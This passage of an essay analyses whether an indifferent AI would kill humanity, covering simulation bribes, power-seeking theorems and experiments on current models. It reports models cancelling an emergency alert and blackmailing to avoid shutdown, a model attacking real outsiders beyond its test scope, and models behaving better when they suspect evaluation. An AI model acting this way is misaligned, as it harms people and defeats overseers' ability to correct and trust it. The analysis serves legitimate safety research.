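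The AI might wait a very long time for a customer. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have taken over the Earth. If they and the AI expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. An AI with a discount rate of only 0.001% a year would value a payment that far off at less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ of its face value. The prospect of a sale can therefore influence only an AI that hardly discounts the future.

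The open letter adds that aliens might distrust an AI that had killed its makers. They might be able to tell whether the people it showed them were survivors or recent copies, perhaps because they had picked up old radio signals from Earth. A reply to the letter, written as advice to the AI, predicts that most of the aliens it met would be AIs, many of which might have escaped from their own makers and would sympathise. Even aliens who disapproved might care more about how the AI treated partners who could hurt it. Killing helpless people is evidence about how an AI treats the weak, so the killing should mainly worry those who expect to become weaker than the AI.

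### Trade without contact

Two agents that can never meet or communicate might still be able to trade if each can predict what the other would do. This is called acausal trade, because neither agent's action causes the other's.

Suppose that humanity keeps control of its future in one world and loses to an AI that wants paperclips in another. The worlds might be very distant parts of the universe, or separate branches of reality if every possible outcome of a quantum event really happens. The winners have billions of galaxies and would gladly give up ten planets to save one Earth. The AI would gladly give up one planet for ten planets' worth of paperclips. They could trade as follows:

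1. The winners work out which AIs people might have lost to and what those AIs would want.
2. They predict which of these AIs would spare people in return for payment.
3. They make paperclips on ten of their own planets for each AI that would, and none for an AI that would not.
4. The AI predicts that the winners will do this, so it spares people.

The trade works only if the AI values paperclips it will never see, and if the winners can predict the AI's behavior well enough to avoid rewarding one that would break the deal. The AI also has to base its decision on what the winners would predict. If it considers only the effects of its actions, it will refuse, because nothing it does can affect a world it has no contact with.

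Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over may well reason in this narrower way, and this is one reason he proposes running real simulations. An AI that might be in a simulation has an ordinary motive to behave well, because the simulators can see what it does and respond. Apart from this difference, he considers his proposal basically the same as acausal trade.

We can check this with a little algebra. Suppose people keep control in a share *q* of worlds and lose to an AI in the rest. In each world where they win, they set aside a share *B* of their resources and divide it equally among *N* simulated AIs. For every 1 − *q* real takeovers there are then *qN* simulated ones, each with a reward of *B*/*N*. Sparing people is better for the AI if *qN* × *B*/*N* > (1 − *q*)*k*, or

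*B* > *k*(1 − *q*) / *q*

Running more simulations makes the AI more confident that it is in a test, but it also makes each reward smaller, and the two effects cancel out. The AI's incentive to spare people therefore depends on how often people win and how much they give.

A commenter warned that a victorious AI could run far more simulations than people could, to reassure its younger self that killing people was safe. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should ignore these extra simulations, because the victor's resources become paperclips whatever its simulated copies do. An AI that cared only about its own experiences might be easier to sway.

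The following table gives the share of their resources that the winners would have to offer, assuming their world is as large as the AI's.

| How often people keep control | To save brain scans (two days' delay) | To shelter people (one month) | To keep Earth livable (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of worlds | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 7 billion | 1 in 560 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 5 million |
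| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1.7% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 17% | More than they have |

People could easily make good on the offer if they win fairly often, but Soares doubts that they do. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may just be unsure whether people win in nearly every world like ours or in almost none. He calculated that if winning required 75 coin tosses to all land the right way, the survivors could not secure even one star for the losers by giving up everything they had. This is about right, since 2⁷⁵ is roughly 20 times the number of stars within reach.

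Greenblatt found odds that low hard to believe. Tiny accidents determine who is born, and he argued that if the birth of one useful researcher, such as Soares, reduced the risk by even one in 10 billion, people must win in at least about that share of worlds. He admitted that such odds would still make trade difficult, as the last row of the table shows. Matolcsi argued that the winners could include civilisations that diverged from ours 200 years ago, and Greenblatt argued that they could include aliens. He guessed that naturally evolved species control about half of all resources, but thought that even a thousandth would probably be enough.

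Soares also objected that the winners might have better uses for their resources, and he guessed that one large flourishing universe would be worth more than twice as much as two small ones. Matolcsi concedes that anyone who just wants as much happiness as possible should refuse to give up ten planets for one. But he needs only a few of the winners to disagree.

The other objection is that people's friends would have to outbid everyone else. An AI in another world might offer the AGI two planets' worth of paperclips to cover the Earth with staples. This is a serious difficulty because nobody knows how many others would make such offers. People's friends have one advantage in that many of them would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas an AI that wants staples would not give up more staples than it received.

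### Property rights among AIs

AIs in the same world could also influence how an AI treats people. The open letter argues that an AI that seizes people's possessions would lose the trust of any AIs it later wanted to trade with, which might demand payment in advance or arm themselves against it. The AI might also worry about the AIs it creates, since it could not closely supervise those in distant star systems. The letter suggests that the AI would be safer if it and its creations all accepted a rule that creations do not destroy their creators.

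Even slight distrust could matter. If trade with other AIs were worth 1% of everything the AI could have, raising the chance of that trade by more than about one in 600 million would justify a month's delay.

But AIs might well respect one another's property and still take people's. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that several AIs could agree on how to divide the universe and "forget to include humanity in negotiations". If they all gained from taking people's land, none would have much reason to hold it against the others. AIs that could inspect one another's code would also have better evidence of whether to trust each other than their past treatment of people.

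Respect for property would not necessarily keep people alive, either, since an AI could outbid them for land and energy without stealing anything.

### How many people would be enough?

Aliens who wanted to study people, or who felt sorry for them, might be satisfied with scans or a few thousand survivors. A small colony might also be enough to show other AIs that an AGI they were dealing with had not exterminated its makers. Matolcsi's offer protects more people because he would reduce the reward in proportion to how many the AI killed. But he would still give the AI 2 planets instead of 10 if it left only a small free population, or if it killed everyone and ran their scans as conscious minds.

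An AI might prefer the smaller reward. Suppose its rewards are in the same ratio but large enough to matter, and let *E* be the full reward multiplied by the odds that it is in a test. Saving only scans loses it about 2 billion stars, compared with 25 billion for sheltering everyone. Saving scans is better than saving nothing if *E*/5 is more than 2 billion stars, so *E* has to be above 10 billion. Sheltering everyone is better still only if

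*E* − 25 billion > *E*/5 − 2 billion

which requires *E* to be above about 29 billion. If *E* is between 10 and 29 billion stars, the AI does best by killing everyone and keeping the scans. To save the people themselves, the winners would have to pay nearly three times as much as it takes to save their scans, or refuse to pay for scans at all.

Even a much larger reward would do little to protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning.

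## Whether an AI with such reasons would act on them

An AI might be able to eliminate people and have more to gain than to lose by it, yet still not do it. People pass up many actions that would benefit them, and premise 5 would be false of an AI that did the same. Philosophers have mostly approached this step by asking whether an AI that would benefit from power over people would try to seize it, and how far it would go.

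### From useful to catastrophic

Many arguments about AI risk go straight from the usefulness of power to a takeover. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides this step into three claims:

1. Some means, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, people would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

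Thorstad uses money as an analogy for power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. One goal taken alone might favour the robbery, but an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for it. He does pursue money to some extent, as he hopes to be paid every month. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. So nearly every AI could find power useful and want some of it without any of them attempting a takeover.

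Even the claim about usefulness requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*.

A common reply to Thorstad is that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't share his scruples. He answers that goals can be wrong without being dangerous, as with an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be dangerous, an AI would have to give far too little weight to people's disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad doubts that developers will build such an AI. The known cases of training that produced the wrong goal often involved very simple systems, such as an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to collect the keys instead. He thinks language models understand morality too well to make comparable mistakes, and cites one model's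 answers to questions he asked it.

I find this only partly reassuring. A con artist can understand honesty without being honest, so an AI's understanding of what people want is weak evidence that it wants the same things. But Thorstad is right that the argument depends on an extreme kind of misalignment, which premise 1 assumes.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model starts from an agent with a particular kind of goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead ask what share of all possible goals would favour a given action. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state the agent could be in.

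In a simplified version of their example, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. It can never leave the room it chooses, but it can stay wherever it likes inside. It wants the highest average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. There are six places it can end up, and 720 ways to assign six different rewards to them.

| First move | Places where the agent can then stay | Distributions that make this move best |
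|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 120 |
| Enter the left room | 2 | 240 |
| Enter the right room | 3 | 360 |

The proof takes any distribution that makes the left room best and swaps the rewards of that room's two places with those of two places in the right room, which makes the right room best. Each distribution that favours the left room therefore has its own partner that favours the right room, and some distributions that favour the right room have no such partner. In general, if the futures available after move A include a relabelled copy of those available after move B, and the agent has no other way to reach either set, then at least as many distributions favour A as favour B.

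Turner and colleagues similarly define an agent's power in a given position as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, the agent can expect a reward of 1/2 after shutting down, 2/3 in the left room and 3/4 in the right room.

The theorem applies to Pac-Man, for example. Death leads to a single "game over" screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

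"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that very farsighted agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The paper does not prove this, and it acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking power disempowers others. Its proofs also cover only agents that choose perfectly, which trained systems rarely do.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

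Thorstad first objects that the theorem is about resisting being switched off, which an AI might do without trying to take over. An AI that was trying to take over would probably resist, but so might one that wanted to keep its options open for a harmless purpose, such as saving the whales.

He then proposes adding a place called Dreamland to the agent's world. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move between many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If we add a Dreamland with 12 states to the example above, there are 18 places to end up, and two-thirds of the distributions favor Dreamland. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there and leave people alone. If that seems absurd because counting one sheep is much like counting another, we can't predict behavior just by counting states. An AI that wants paperclips would avoid Dreamland because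 there are no paperclips there. That is also a good reason to expect it to avoid shutdown, but it depends on knowing what the AI wants.

Thorstad's most important objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearranged versions of that goal. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18 make a crime the best choice. That does not give him a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not set his values at random, and training does not set an AI's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage dangerous power-seeking.

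### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds little reason to expect catastrophe. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and makes three assumptions about what we know of its desires. First, we don't expect it to like any possible world more than another. Second, for any given amount, it is as likely to like a world that much more than average as that much less. Third, knowing how much it likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others.

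Given any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With more options, or a series of choices, some biases appear:

- **Predictable results.** An action that could lead to many worlds has an expected value that averages over them, and averages tend to be middling. An action with a predictable result is more often the best one available, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration, the chances that Sia will choose each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%.
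- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires now would make it choose the first. If it keeps them, it can take whichever prize it prefers. Treating the three possible results as equally likely to be its favourite, it has a two-thirds chance of keeping its desires.
- **More choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for another, and there are ten prizes in all. Today's has only a 10% chance of being its favourite, so it has a 90% chance of waiting.

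Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that we should not give Sia better than even odds of making choices that promote its survival. Even its bias towards having more choices could get it killed. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia is biased towards playing.

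He finds it equally unclear whether Sia would be biased towards exterminating people. Their deaths might protect its future choices, but a world without other agents might leave it fewer choices. A plan to kill everyone would also depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict. Even an action Sia is biased towards may be very unlikely. For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

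These biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that an early action might leave more choices open but also leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes a standard reason to expect AIs to keep their goals, arguing that rationality about means does not require an agent to do so.

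Gallow's result is only somewhat reassuring. Under his assumptions, an AI making a one-off choice among three actions has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, which would be terrifying if one of them were killing everyone. With ten actions, the minimum falls to about 0.2%, so it depends heavily on how we divide up the options.

Gallow also makes the unrealistic assumption that an AI's desires for similar worlds are independent. An AI that wants paperclips will like a world with a million of them almost exactly as much as a world with a million and one. Gallow accepts that critics should look for flaws in how he assigns probabilities to desires, but he asks what they would use instead.

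Clark avoids the problem by assuming that the AI has a goal that takes time to achieve. An early shutdown would set back such a goal, whatever an AI with random desires would favour. This seems a good answer about survival, since developers mostly build AIs for work that takes time. But the AI might have easier ways to keep running than killing people.

### When near-absolute power is available

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis that Gallow and Thorstad criticise. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can set the odds of different outcomes in more ways. If one option lets an agent with random goals do everything another option would and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option also expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

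Real choices seldom fit these descriptions, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that without knowing more about an agent's goals, we can't always say which of two options it is more likely to choose. In an example adapted from his proof, an agent faces ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the agent's chance of a good outcome.

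| What the agent wants | Can rule out one outcome | Can triple one outcome | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything but one bad outcome | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Only one particular outcome | 11% | 25% | 100% |

The two agents disagree about which limited power is better, but for both, no power is better than absolute power. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. The agent in the top row gains nothing from absolute power if it can already rule out the outcome it dislikes.

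Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than they seem to. In the prize game, having 1,000 prizes to choose from instead of ten raises Sia's chance of waiting from 90% to 99.9%. A bias towards more choices can therefore become overwhelming when one option offers almost every choice, as a successful takeover would. But if nobody can get close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks his results may be little help in predicting what AIs will do.

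He doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals. He also thinks the exact odds hardly matter for deciding whether to be concerned, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

### Many values instead of one goal

All these models assume that the agent can rank outcomes consistently. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no intelligence capable of handling the real world works this way. Evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as pain, taste and fear, and each guides choices in its own circumstances. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once the hunger eases. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful because competing values limit the extreme solutions that any single value would favour.

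Heylighen argues that an AI with one overriding goal would be unable to act because it would have too many possibilities to evaluate. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, termites and nesting birds. Language models avoid this by learning from human writing which next steps are plausible. Since most of that writing reflects ordinary morality, he expects that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

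The argument about paralysis would also rule out successful chess programs. Heylighen himself estimates that a game of chess has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, yet programs that aim only to win beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of them. An AI could likewise use learned shortcuts to pursue one goal, dealing with the biggest obstacles to its paperclips without listing every obstacle.

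The strongest answer to the rest of his argument is that what an AI values matters much more than how many values it has. An AI could value a thousand things, all of which might require land or energy, and still place no value on people. Tarsney's results would still apply, because a consistent ranking of outcomes can combine any number of values. If the AI's values were too inconsistent for that, it might be harder to predict but no safer. Its priorities could change every day, but if it eliminated people on one of those days, a later change could not undo it.

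Human history also counts against the idea that having many values is enough. Heylighen attributes wars, coups and poisonings to a drive for dominance that natural selection gave our ancestors, and the people responsible had as many values as anyone else. He replies in effect that AI has no such drive, because developers and users select it for usefulness to them. That may be true, but then people's safety depends on AI lacking one dangerous value and having learned some good ones. An AI that had learned to care about people would not fit premise 1.

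### Power without elimination

Thorstad's three claims and the results of Turner, Gallow and Tarsney are all about power or the means to it. At most, they support the prediction that an AI would disempower people, and an AI can hold nearly all the power while everyone is still alive.

One person's power need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and refuse to defer, one person's power limits another's, but an AI could win such a contest by making people unable to resist.

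If anything, the reasoning about options counts against elimination once the AI is in control. Suppose it could end up in any of six futures, three with people and three without. Killing everyone now would leave only the three without people, while waiting would keep all six available, because the AI could still kill people later. There are 720 ways to assign six different rewards to these futures. In half of them the best future includes people, so waiting is better. In the other half waiting is just as good, provided that the AI loses nothing by it. This restates the argument from option value in the terms of the power-seeking theorem.

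The option of having people around later gives them little protection if the AI fits premise 1. A strictly indifferent AI ranks a world with people exactly level with an otherwise identical world without them, so the option is worth nothing to it unless people might be useful. Without that possible use, even a tiny disadvantage of waiting would be enough to favour eliminating them. A random goal, by contrast, would almost never rank the two worlds exactly level, and it would be as likely to favour the people as to disfavour them.

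The theorems can't establish such a disadvantage. The argument for elimination also needs the premise that even powerless people are worth removing, or are not worth the trouble of protecting. They might occupy land the AI wants, have a tiny chance of regaining power, or live on a planet that the AI's industry is overheating. These considerations decide whether premise 4 is true, and an AI's general tendency to seek power can't replace them.

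Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also suggest that an AI might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. Countries seek power without wiping out all their competitors, and one reason may be that they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. An AI that fits premise 1 has no such concern. Countries may also hold back because a war of extermination would be dangerous or would destroy things they want. An indifferent AI would have similar reasons only while people could hurt it or were useful to it.

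### If the AI really is indifferent

Several of these objections are doubts that anyone will build the AI described in premise 1. Thorstad thinks training is unlikely to produce such extreme misalignment, Heylighen thinks language models absorb human values, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI might care modestly about people. If they are right, the argument may never apply to a real AI. But these objections give no reason to think an indifferent AI would spare people if someone did build one.

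Gallow's result and Thorstad's objection about rearranged goals undermine the inference that an AI is dangerous just because it is intelligent. But once we know that an AI is indifferent to people and wants something that requires their land, we don't need to guess what a random goal would favour.

Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank include fairness and the rule of law as well as concern for other people's welfare. An AI that never broke the law would not rob the bank even if it placed no value on the customers. Tarsney similarly allows that an AI might be averse to seeking power even when power would serve its other goals, but he points out that if we know nothing about its preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely. Developers can try to make the aversion more likely through training. Strict indifference to people therefore does not settle whether an AI would eliminate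 them.

How much such a rule would protect people depends on its strength. Thorstad admits that he bends his own scruples from time to time. Suppose an AI treats breaking its rule against killing as a loss of a billionth of everything it could have. A patient AI would then wait a month to shelter people, since it would lose only one sixty-billionth by waiting. But the rule would not stop it from killing them during a takeover if that raised its chance of winning by one percentage point. Only a rule that the AI would not trade for any gain, or one with an enormous weight, would protect people in both situations.

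To protect people from an indifferent AI, the rule would also have to forbid it to let them die as a side effect of its projects, which is much more demanding than a rule against murder. An AI that refused to attack anyone might still build a Dyson sphere that left the Earth in the dark, because it would not be aiming at anyone's death. One that obeyed the law might first get the law changed, or buy up farmland at prices nobody else could afford.

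Finally, an AI might fail to act on its reasons because it is imperfectly rational or busy with something else. That could save people from being killed deliberately, but not from being killed as a side effect of the AI's industry.

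## What experiments on present AI systems show

Premises 1 and 5 depend partly on what training does to an AI, so experiments on existing models can help test them. Premise 1 would be false of a model that valued people's lives for their own sake, and premise 5 of one that refused to harm people even when harming them served its goal. Researchers have looked for both kinds of model, though always with far less at stake than humanity's survival.

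### A refusal in conversation

Thorstad, who doubts that training will produce extreme misalignment, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the example, a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test drugs on them. It harms people because they are useful for its research. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it refused and replied that its goal would be "to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently".

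This shows that GPT-4o could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it. It is weak evidence of what the model would do, because refusing didn't require it to give anything up. Thorstad also pointed out the harm in his question, whereas an AI in the middle of a long task has to notice the harm on its own. GPT-4o also answered as if it wanted to save lives, rather than really accepting the goal he gave it, so we learn little about an AI that only wanted a quick cure.

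### The 2025 simulations

In Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" simulations, published in 2025, models from several developers did office work at fictional companies and could take actions as well as write replies. The models learned that someone planned to shut them down or replace them, and some blackmailed that person.

In the most extreme scenario, the executive in charge of shutting the model down was trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels. An automatic alert would call the emergency services unless the model cancelled it. Most of the models cancelled it, the programmer Simon Willison reported. Lawfare, a website about law and security, took this to mean that current models had "virtually no hard red lines" when their goals or their own survival were at stake.

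Willison called the blackmail scenario particularly contrived. Willison (2026) later quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Tests built to produce a dramatic failure can show that the failure is possible, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

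The lethal scenario doesn't establish premise 1 either. If a model lets a man die so that it can keep running, it values his life less than what it gains by surviving, but it may still value his life somewhat. The argument for elimination works only if that value is almost exactly zero. An AI that would kill one person to avoid replacement might still give up a sixty-billionth of the universe to keep everyone else alive.

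### Training models out of it

Anthropic has since greatly reduced this behavior in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues attributed it mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In the simulations, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from human writing about how AIs behave, much of it science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, a model that cancels the emergency call may be acting out a familiar story rather than showing a settled indifference to people, though a real person trapped in the server room would be in the same danger either way.

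Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasons | about 3% |
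| Nearly three times as much material of this kind | about 1% |

A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised *users* about their ethical dilemmas, worked about as well as the largest set and improved the model's behavior more on a broader range of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models, so a model can pass a test like this without becoming much safer in general.

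None of these three tests involved killing anyone, and most of the experiments used small and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they didn't test. The results give some reason to doubt that models will remain willing to harm people for their goals, which bears on premise 5. They provide less evidence against premise 1. In one example of its reasoning, the retrained model rejected blackmail because that would violate someone's privacy and undermine a legitimate company decision. An AI could strictly follow such principles without valuing the person they protected.

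### How models weigh lives against other things

If a model were indifferent to people, the severity of a harm to them shouldn't affect its choices, other things being equal. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether severity matters to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had it compare goals with one another and harms with one another, and used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. The stakes ranged from short delays to life-threatening injuries and 100 deaths. They then asked whether it would commit a given harm to preserve a given goal. Its choices roughly followed the rule

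tendency to choose harm ≈ *α* + *β* × importance − *γ* × severity

where *α*, *β* and *γ* are constants and the tendency is the logarithm of the odds. The rule accounted for more than half of the variation in choices that Jaipersaud and Creager had not used to fit it.

Qwen took severity into account, at least when it chose between written options. But if the same pattern held at higher stakes, an important enough goal would outweigh any harm. An AI that cared somewhat about people but had no absolute rule against killing them would behave this way.

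Jaipersaud and Creager also put the model in simulated work environments, where it might have to read through a mailbox to discover the conflict. They split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

harm rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A 5% harm rate could mean that a model always decides and chooses harm one time in 20, or that it decides in only a tenth of runs and chooses harm in half of them. Qwen's low rates in these environments came mostly from runs in which it neither committed the harm nor refused to. A more capable model would probably reach a decision more often, so a low harm rate in a weak model isn't necessarily a sign of good values.

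In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much AI models value human lives. They asked five models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 50, such as saving a life in a particular part of the world, receiving money, saving animals or preventing the AI's own shutdown. Each model made 122,500 choices, some in response to bare questions and others as part of a task such as writing a news article or a school essay.

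Earlier research had found that models generally prefer saving a life to receiving money. Trhlik and colleagues found that models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money equivalent to a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog script, and for none in the other three tasks.

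These shifts matter less for the argument than they might seem to, because a patient AI would lose little by sparing people. Suppose it valued humanity's survival at a billionth of everything it could have. If a change of context divided that value by 2.47, the result would still be about 24 times what the AI would lose by waiting a month. A more serious problem is that we don't know whether these choices reflect values at all. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects.

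### Attacking a real person

The best evidence about how AI systems act comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but it also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it attacked a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. The model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

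Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation and gave Mythos 5 more and more evidence that its target was a real outsider. As the evidence increased, the model became more likely to call the attack harmful when they asked, but it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 additions to its notes. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

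This is roughly what we would expect of an AI that follows orders but doesn't care about people. Whether its victim was real made no difference to what it did, while a prohibition nearly always stopped it. But Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the target was simulated, and the researchers identified no clearly invalid reasons for believing that it was real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task. An indifferent AI wouldn't need to persuade itself that nobody would get hurt, unless training had taught it to look for an excuse. So the incident is evidence that any concern the model had for people was easy to override, but not that it had none.

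It also confirms the doubts about Thorstad's test. Mythos 5 could give the right answer in conversation and do the opposite during a task, and five of the six other models in the replay also frequently carried out attacks they would have called harmful. Jaipersaud and Creager, by contrast, found that Qwen's choice almost perfectly predicted the action it took immediately afterwards. A model's statements may therefore predict its next step well in a simple scenario but be a poor guide to its conduct during a long, difficult task.

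Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would attack outsiders.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted an attack on an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
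| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might well have attacked if it had been better at hacking. An AI able to take over the world would face few practical obstacles, so a model's restraint gives us reason to expect the same of its successors only if such obstacles weren't what stopped it. All these results come from hacking challenges, and an AI willing to attack a stranger's software isn't necessarily willing to kill people.

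### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave worse in such experiments than it would in the real world if it thinks its victims are simulated, because it expects nobody to get hurt. It may behave better if it thinks someone is checking its ethics. In the hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people.

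Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Claude models that succeeded it did so much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests.

A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects an ethics test, and otherwise attacks in a share *a* of runs. If it is suspicious in a share *s* of them, researchers will measure an attack rate of

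(1 − *s*) × *a*

If a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 30% of the rest, its measured attack rate will be only 3%. Researchers can analyze the runs without suspicion separately, but they may have few of them, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after testers wrongly told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests such break-ins are rare, though most of those transcripts probably came from tasks that gave the model no reason to break into anything.

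These mistakes are also a problem for Matolcsi's plan, which relies on an AI behaving well in case it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had no reward to gain by behaving well, and it used the idea that its target was simulated as an excuse to attack.

Better simulations may reduce the problem, but nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world and see what it does. So every test must be fake in some way, and a superintelligence would be better than any current model at noticing what is fake.

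### Good behavior that depends on the grader

Even a model that never detected that it was being tested might treat people well for a reason that wouldn't last. Developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. A model may learn to do what the task's designers wanted or to get high scores, and its behavior looks the same either way whenever the grader rewards what the designers wanted.

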